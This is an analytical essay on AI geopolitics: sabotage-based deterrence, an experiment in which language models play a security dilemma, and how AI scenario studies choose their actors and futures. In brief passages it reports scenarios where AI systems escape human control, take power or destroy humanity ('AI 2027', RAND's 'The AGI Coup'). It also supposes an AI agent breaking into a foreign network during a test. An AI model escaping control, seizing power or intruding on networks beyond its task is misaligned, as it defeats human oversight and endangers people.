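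The argument starts from the claim that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival close to doing so could spy on the project, corrupt its software, launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. If every leading state knows that a bid for dominance would provoke such attacks, none has much to gain from making one. Under the proposal, states would build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance which steps would provoke which response, to keep a strike from leading to a wider war.

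To deter a rival by threatening sabotage, a state must carry out the threat only if the rival goes too far. In Root's basic game, each side prefers sabotage whatever the other does, so neither can avoid being sabotaged by holding back. The proposal therefore needs a limit that both sides can recognise, which is hard to define when software improves gradually.

Deterrence becomes harder as more states compete. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that a victim may be unable to tell who is behind a cyberattack or covert sabotage, which weakens any threat to retaliate. The victim has one obvious suspect if only two states are capable of the attack, but four if five are, and one of those four might want the two leaders to blame each other.

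The risk of false alarms also grows with the number of competitors. Each of n states has to judge n − 1 rivals, which makes n(n − 1) judgements. If each state has a 2 percent chance a year of wrongly concluding that a given rival is about to break away, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a year is 4 percent with two states, 11 percent with three and 33 percent with five.

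Some third states would also have more reason to attack than the leaders would. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival may tolerate a race if it believes it can win. China might believe this, but Russia could not, and it has few data centres to lose if a victim retaliates in kind. Other states could be hit without having joined the race, because American companies own data centres in Europe and the Gulf, and a strike on one would be an attack on its host country. States other than the leading powers can also carry out such strikes, as Ukraine showed when its drones hit Russian data centres.

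The best reply is that deterrence has to restrain only states that could actually achieve dominance, and at present there are at most two. Hendrycks and his co-authors also treat smaller actors as a separate problem, for which they recommend tight control of advanced chips and model weights. This reply accounts for third states as competitors, but not for those that might carry out sabotage or host the targets. It also does not address weights that a developer has already published, because destroying a data centre does not destroy the copies.

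James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that AI will not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack in advance and the defender could add decoys or isolate its systems. If he is right, falling behind in AI would be less dangerous than proponents of sabotage assume. Mueller answers that a government may attack because it believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to become invulnerable.

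### An experiment with language models

Researchers can rerun a game with an extra player, which they cannot do with great powers in history. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had large language models play a security dilemma, a situation in which states that want only safety may still attack out of fear. In each round, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. A player did best by attacking while the others did nothing. The second-best outcome was peace for all, and the third was a war in which everyone attacked. A player did worst by doing nothing while somebody else attacked.

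Each of four models played 20 games per condition against copies of itself, for a total of 80 games per condition. War broke out in 65 percent of two-player games and 81.3 percent of three-player games. This increase of 16.3 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval: about 7 to 25 points).

A third player might cause more wars simply because there is one more player who could attack. If two players choose independently and stay peaceful together 35 percent of the time, each stays peaceful with a probability of √0.35, or about 0.59. Three such players would all stay peaceful 0.59³ of the time, or about 21 percent, so war would break out in 79 percent of games. The observed rate was 81.3 percent, so the third player appears to have barely changed how the others behaved.

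However, the 79 percent comes from combining four very different models. The same calculation for each model separately gives another answer.

| Model | War with 2 players | Expected with 3 if behaviour stays the same | Observed with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 71% | 81% |

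An extra player alone would have raised the average by about six points, because GPT-5 and Gemini were already near the maximum and Sonnet never attacked in two-player games. The remaining ten points imply that the models became more aggressive. Most of that increase comes from Sonnet, which started no wars in 20 two-player games but fought in six of 20 three-player games. With samples this small, a model with a true war rate of 14 percent in two-player games would still have about a 5 percent chance of going to war in none of 20, and its expected rate with three players would be 20 percent without it becoming more aggressive.

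The pattern of attacks also contradicts the assumption of independence. If all players had shared the same independent chance of attacking, both would have attacked at the same time in about 13 of the 80 two-player games. They did so in 27, partly because copies of one model tend to reason alike. The more alike players choose, the fewer extra wars a third one should add, so the 79 percent benchmark was too high. Individual players also attacked more often in the three-player games (149 of 240, or 62 percent) than in the two-player games (79 of 160, or 49 percent), which suggests that their behaviour changed. The models' written reasoning in the three-player games also dealt more with striking first and less with the value of continued peace.

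The experiment supports Waltz more than Deutsch and Singer, but its rules favour that result. An attack hits every other player at once, so players cannot concentrate on one rival, form an alliance or mediate. Almost all the wars began in the first round, before players could learn from each other's behaviour. Chupilkin warns against treating the models as stand-ins for governments.

Other changes to the two-player game had larger effects than adding a third player. When the models were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. When they could send each other public, non-binding messages, the share of games ending in war fell from 65 to 42.5 percent. Chupilkin did not test messages among three players, so it is unclear whether messages would offset the effect of an extra rival.

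### What Washington and Beijing can settle by themselves

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen that November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not say which, and China, in its account, called for AI to stay under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this commitment.

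Richardson's model gives a rough idea of what two states can achieve without the others. With three identical states, k = 0.3 and a = 0.5, spending would keep growing. If two of them stop reacting to each other, spending levels off, even though the third still reacts to both and both still react to it. Cutting their reaction to each other from 0.3 to below 0.14 is also enough. With four such states, spending keeps growing even if two of them ignore each other entirely. Two-party talks can therefore calm a race with one outsider of similar weight, as long as that outsider doesn't respond by arming faster, but not a race with two such outsiders.

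The incident channel is the most useful result so far, because Washington and Beijing can use it without agreeing on definitions or getting anyone else's consent. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test that went wrong, a quick explanation could prevent Beijing from treating it as an attack. The two governments could also promise not to sabotage each other's data centres, or agree on limits for the most capable models. Hardly anyone else can build such models today, so a two-state agreement would cover most of the problem until a third country caught up.

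A promise to keep humans involved is harder to rely on, because an inspector who examines a drone cannot tell whether its operator will approve each target or let the software choose, and a single update can change this. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the collection edited at RAND, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so similar that checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example through special hardware. Washington and Beijing could start the cartel and use their control of chips and models to press others to join.

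That pressure would be weakest for cheap autonomous weapons, which need neither a frontier model nor many advanced chips. Turkey is the leading seller of armed drones, and Russia and Ukraine have the most experience using AI-guided drones in combat. Unless these three also accepted limits, an American and Chinese promise to keep humans in charge would not cover the states most likely to give up human control first.

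## How scenario studies choose their actors and futures

A scenario study describes several possible futures, usually without estimating how likely each one is. Researchers first choose which uncertainties to vary and which governments or companies can act. Those choices can determine how many powers the scenarios include before anyone writes them. Countries like Turkey, Russia and Ukraine rarely make important decisions in published scenarios about AI, although each of these three could make a limit on autonomous weapons fail by ignoring it.

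### How nine questions became five futures

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) explain their method in unusual detail in *Advanced AI*, a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. They listed 25 factors that might shape AI and kept nine that seemed important and fairly independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers.

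The team then discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. Its four published rules, applied strictly, would cut the 512 combinations to 210. The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, which it revised after comments from a panel of 20 experts.

Under one rule, the team discarded every future in which the United States and China race for AI dominance before AI can automate AI research, because it thought AI would not become a high enough priority for national security until then. This excludes a future in which general AI stalls while the two governments race to develop drones and command software. Ukraine and Russia are already in such a race. Two of the nine questions concern the balance between the United States and China, and none concerns the strength of any other country.

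*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five futures, each with two endings. In "Plateau", progress stalls, smaller models spread, and the top company of one EU country almost matches the American and Chinese front-runners. Talk of an arms race fades because defence analysts stop expecting AI to give either side a decisive advantage. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate, and in one ending even governments may be unable to challenge them. In "Diplomacy", a serious AI incident slows development. "Arms Race" describes a state-backed contest between the United States and China, and "Takeoff" describes a rapid advance to superintelligence.

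Expert comments and outside events changed some of these futures. "Arms Race" originally led to war, but the experts persuaded the team to add an ending in which the rivals avoid direct conflict and the world stays divided. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team gave "Takeoff" an ending with developers in more countries after strong open-weight models appeared in China. With other experts or a cut-off later than April 2025, the scenarios might have had a different number of powers.

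### Carnegie's four worlds

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment published a matrix with only two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium. It is meant to help middle powers choose a strategy, so it does not count military powers, but each of its four worlds has implications for how many there would be.

In "Chokepoint World", which combines fast progress with a large premium, American models pull away from Chinese ones, and national security agencies push to limit who may use them. The United States would be the only pole in general models, and probably in the command software that relies on them. Washington would decide what allied armies could use. China could still be a pole in autonomous weapons if its factories made up for its weaker models.

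If progress is slow and the best models have a large premium over open or cheap ones, followers would have years to find substitutes, but the number of leaders is unclear. The best open models are now Chinese, so a large premium would normally mean that China had fallen behind and one country led. But if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models and kept pace in private, the premium would be just as large and there would be two leaders.

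**If progress is fast and the premium is small**, almost any state could obtain a nearly current model. States with enough chips to run many copies and armies that could change their methods quickly would have the advantage. The United States and China would probably remain the only poles because of their chips and factories, but a well-organised smaller state would be closer behind them. An army that was slow to change would be in more danger than it is today, since its enemies could upgrade every few months.

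If AI progress is slow and better models bring only a small advantage, general-purpose models would give major armies little edge over one another. Budgets, industry, geography and nuclear weapons would determine the number of powers, as they do in the general balance of power. Countries such as Ukraine and Turkey would have the most room to gain from using ordinary technology cleverly, though this alone would not make them poles.

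The Carnegie team acknowledges that its two variables, the speed of frontier progress and the size of the premium, are linked. When the frontier moves faster, a lag of the same number of months produces a larger premium, so the premium can stay small during fast progress only if copying speeds up as much as invention does.

### Futures seen from Washington

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), combines two ways of developing AGI with four outcomes. Either several actors race closely or one leads, and AGI then strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops. The researchers interviewed 26 experts and wrote one scenario for each of the eight combinations. They chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, so the number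 of scenarios with a given structure is not evidence of how probable that structure is.

In "The New '90s", the United States is more than a year ahead of everyone else, and in "Authoritarian Advantage" China benefits most. "Cold War 2" has two roughly equal powers. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", developers in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but America and its allies withhold chips from their rivals and widen their lead. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is so cheap that companies, criminals and radicals acquire it, at the expense of states. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems themselves take power. Of the last two scenarios, one describes a treaty that both powers secretly evade, and the other describes a desperate Chinese move, perhaps against Taiwan, to stop America's lead from growing.

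None of the eight scenarios has a third state as a pole, and the scale of outcomes could hardly show one, because it measures only the gains and losses of the United States and its adversaries. If India rose at the expense of both, the scale would show only that both had weakened. Even bipolarity fits the scale awkwardly, with "Cold War 2" placed in the column for American adversaries because the United States loses its edge. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth outcome, in which both sides gain relative to the rest of the world, but they give it no column because such gains tend to favour one side. That outcome is the closest to what Segal and Kahl describe.

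Whether defence can keep pace with attack also affects the number of powers, though neither axis includes this assumption. In "The New '90s", AI is better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so the US government takes control of development and restricts access. In the coalition scenario, defence keeps pace, so the technology can safely spread among allies.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) uses three binary questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The article is about American strategy, and Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025.

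| Copying and China's choice | Superintelligence | AI that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy, China racing | Arms race | Long innovation race |
| Hard to copy, China not racing | The United States alone at the top | Comfortable American lead |
| Easy to copy, China racing | Uncontrolled spread | Race to spread systems abroad |
| Easy to copy, China not racing | Brief American lead | Open models dominate |

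Sullivan and Feldman say that they model only China because it is currently the main American rival at the frontier, and that the matrix would have to change if others emerged. The simplification is understandable, because two binary questions about technology and one about each of k rivals produce 2^(2+k) worlds, which is eight with one rival and 128 with five.

Leaving out other rivals does little harm where copying is hard, since a third country could not catch up quickly anyway, but it is more serious where copying is easy. The brief American lead in the bottom row depends on no country racing, but the questions establish this only for China. If Japan or a group of European states raced, the lead could end even sooner. The article briefly concedes that another actor might overtake the United States.

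### Bego's four trends

Bego's Chatham House paper follows four trends from 2025 and early 2026 over a fairly short period, rather than crossing variables. It assumes that technology advances steadily and deliberately leaves out AGI.

The first trend is the boom in defence technology. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Bego argues that military orders can help a small country's wider AI industry grow, as Pentagon contracts once helped Silicon Valley. South Korea has used its constant readiness for war with the North to bring large technology companies into arms production, and now exports weapons to Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Israel ranks 29th by GDP but seventh in AI, according to one index.

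The investment figures give only limited support to the idea that others are catching up. EU investment in AI with both civilian and military uses grew by about 80 percent in 2025, but total American and European investment in defence start-ups more than doubled. The two figures cover different kinds of company, but if they were comparable, American investment would have grown faster than European investment, from a base about three times as large.

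The second trend, which Bego calls "patriotic tech", is closer ties between technology companies and their governments. Between 2018 and 2022, the Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology firms. Such ties help a small state concentrate scarce money and engineers on shared goals. They also make foreign customers distrust the companies and look for alternatives.

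This distrust contributes to the third trend, the pursuit of AI that no foreign government can withhold. Many governments now accept higher costs or less mature products in return for control. This could create several competing blocs with incompatible technology.

The fourth trend is growing doubt that AI investments will pay off. If investors lost confidence, money might move from frontier models to cheaper open ones, which would help countries that are better at using AI than at inventing it. But as Bego recognises, the second trend could prevent this, because a government that considers its AI companies vital to national security may pay to keep them going. The four trends therefore do not all lead towards multipolarity.

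### Small states as an audience

*AI amid the US-China Rivalry* (Colmenares-Zapata, 2025), from Ecuador's Institute of Advanced National Studies, is written for small states. It uses expert surveys to choose two variables, the use of technology to manipulate data and the militarisation of space, and presents four scenarios looking ahead to 2050. In one, the United States and China fight in cyberspace but cooperate in space. In another, they compete fiercely in both. In a third, they largely disarm, and in the last, they militarise space while digital technology stagnates.

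All four futures have two powers because neither variable could change that number. Small states receive sensible advice in each future, such as protecting critical infrastructure and taking part in talks on AI and space law, but nothing they do affects how the rivalry develops. Cheap autonomous weapons are not a variable, although the advice mentions drones. The scenarios include bases on Mars but not a small state using such weapons to hold off a much larger one, which would have been less speculative.

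### Why fast progress removes the middle powers

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells one detailed story with two endings. AI systems take over more and more of the research at a fictional American company, while a Chinese rival steals one of its models. If the race continues, AI escapes human control and destroys humanity. If the American project slows down to make its AI safe, the United States keeps its lead. Other governments protest but cannot change either ending. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, projects that these governments will have almost no computing power with which to compete.

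*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the expectation behind such stories the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will be able to disarm all others easily. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of the AI, so no state wins. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work but does not let one state defeat the rest. Of the three, only the replacement doctrine is compatible with a lasting multipolar world.

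The same team's *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that states fail to agree on limits and examines what they would do. The superpowers race until one of them achieves permanent dominance, someone loses control of the AI, or a state that is falling behind attacks before it is too late. Middle powers can neither compete nor stop the race. The best they can do is the "Vassal's Wager", an alliance with one superpower in the hope that it wins. For this to work, the superpower must finish first, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war and then respect its partners' sovereignty. Even if each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had been met, all four would hold only 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴).

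The result comes from assuming that access to AI capabilities alone decides everything else. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* adds that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow.

Suppose that AI capability doubles every six months and the leader is six months ahead. The leader then stays twice as capable as the follower. If each doubling instead takes 20 percent less time than the one before, the follower goes through the same stages and remains six months behind, but after 25 months the leader is about 11 times as capable. A constant lag in time can therefore become a very large gap in capability, provided that progress keeps accelerating and shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data do not slow it down.

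Even an enormous lead in AI has to be turned into weapons, and slow production or slow adoption can cancel it. China has a large share of the world's industrial robots, so it might mass-produce a new weapon first even if American AI had designed a similar one months earlier. Cyberattacks don't require factories, however, so a leading state that could disable its rivals' forces with software alone might win before they caught up.

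The model's treatment of suppliers is also weaker than it seems. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding critical goods, but the model discounts this because superpowers could build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Some proponents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence between 2026 and 2029. If the race lasts only two or three years, a superpower may not have time to replace a supplier. The leader could still finish with the chips it already has, so suppliers would have to withhold goods early.

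*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* says that if AI progress levels off before AI automates research, no single factor decides the outcome and prediction becomes harder. It lists dangers for middle powers in that case, including the loss of diplomatic leverage as foreign companies automate their economies, but does not model their strategies in detail. Bego's paper covers roughly this future. The two works contradict each other much less than their conclusions suggest, because each leaves out the conditions the other depends on.

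Middle powers can regain influence even if progress stays fast. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* expects them to fall far behind by default, but argues that the United States needs their help to beat China and might offer access to frontier AI and military technology in return. It adds that most of the other inputs AI needs to produce economic value are outside the United States, so much of the gain could go to other countries if they kept that access. The argument is strongest before any state has overwhelming power, since such a state would no longer need to bargain.

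Middle powers are powerless in the earlier model partly because each acts alone. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* relaxes the assumption that states cannot coordinate and proposes a binding agreement among middle powers that does not initially require the superpowers' cooperation.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that international relations could move "from anarchy to hierarchy" if one state gained a decisive advantage. That state would be the only pole, and the others could not balance against it.

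### Which actors make decisions

| Study | Actors whose decisions shape the outcome | Actors that mostly react |
|---|---|---|
| Winter-Levy and colleagues | United States, leading companies, middle powers | States with no place in the AI supply chain |
| Pavel and colleagues | United States, China, American allies as a group; companies, non-state groups and AI systems in some scenarios | Individual middle powers |
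| Sullivan and Feldman | United States, China | American allies, AI companies |
| Özcan and colleagues | United States, China, AI companies, the EU in some futures | Most other states |
| Bego | Many governments, companies and investors | None by design |
| Colmenares-Zapata | United States, China | Small states |
| *AI 2027* | American and Chinese governments, their leading developers, AI systems | All other governments |
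| Amadori and colleagues' model | Superpowers | Middle powers, AI companies |

Some of these eight studies share people and data, so the prominence of the United States and China in them is not independent evidence from eight sources. The Centre for Future Generations consulted two of the people behind *AI 2027* and used that project's compute projections as a benchmark. It also consulted RAND's Jeff Alstott, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. Daan Juijn worked on both the Centre's scenarios and "Europe 2031".

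Authors also tend to centre their scenarios on their own government or readers. A Canadian workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, lists relative economic and military decline from slow adoption among its main dangers. This is an obvious worry for a middle power, but it is not one of the four outcomes in the RAND study.

### Add the actor and see what changes

Leaving out an actor, as with Europe, is a harmless simplification if nothing that actor might plausibly do would change the study's conclusion. To test this, the analyst adds the actor with the resources it could realistically have in time, gives it its best move and lets the others respond. If the conclusion changes, the argument depended on the omission. The test works only if the study's measure of success can capture the change, which is a problem for RAND's scale of outcomes.

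If every country other than the United States gave China all its compute, China's share in Epoch AI's estimates would rise from 10 to 28 percent. That is 39 percent of the American total, just below the 40 percent threshold for a pole, so India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states cannot change the number of compute poles today by switching sides.

Japan and South Korea matter more as suppliers. RAND's coalition scenario depends on both countries helping to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. If either stopped, China could narrow the gap, and the scenario might turn into "Cold War 2". Pavel and colleagues say that divisions among allies would undermine this future. "The New '90s" avoids the problem by assuming that the United States hardly needs other countries, though it now relies heavily on them for chips.

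Including India would not change a forecast about frontier models, since none of the notable models of 2025 were Indian. India could change the race to spread systems abroad, because its 1.4 billion people make it a very large market and it may buy from several sides. It also matters to the military balance in Asia, since its military budget is a little over a quarter of China's and the two countries have a disputed border. A study that assumes China can send all its best autonomous weapons to the Taiwan Strait has to explain how China would guard that border without them.

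The Gulf states offer money, electricity and sites for data centres. Sullivan and Feldman note that some American companies would like to build abroad to get these and looser rules. Chatham House describes the United Arab Emirates as a valued partner of the United States, "not a vassal state", which contrasts with the Vassal's Wager. Both descriptions could be right at different times. The Emirates have influence while American companies need capital and electricity, but would lose much of it if one superpower gained a decisive lead.

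**AI companies** are the most serious omission in studies that treat each government and its developers as one actor. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government cannot count on its suppliers' consent. A company might refuse military work, publish a model's weights or build its next data centre overseas. Such choices could delay the American side, and in a race with a lead of only months, a delay could change the winner, though it would not create a third national power. Two-player formal games have the same weakness when each player stands for a whole country.

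A split in NATO could change the number of actors in a scenario, even without any new technology. For example, if European members refused to enforce American export controls, a study that treats the alliance as one bloc would have to replace it with at least two actors.

Governments can also change an outcome by doing nothing. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht observes that many people expect a bipolar order in which other advanced economies accept their place under one of the two leaders. Leicht doubts they will fill this role well, because their governments underestimate how quickly AI is advancing and are mishandling their position. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that middle powers may fall further behind, but adds that the leaders still depend on other countries, which is an obstacle to dominance.

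In an interview that Reed published, Leicht proposed that allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a third of what the largest American technology companies invested in 2025. Such a coalition does not exist yet, but it is the actor most likely to change these studies. If progress were slow, it could become a third maker of frontier models and change the result of almost every study in the table, but if someone won the race within two years, the coalition would still be building its data centres.
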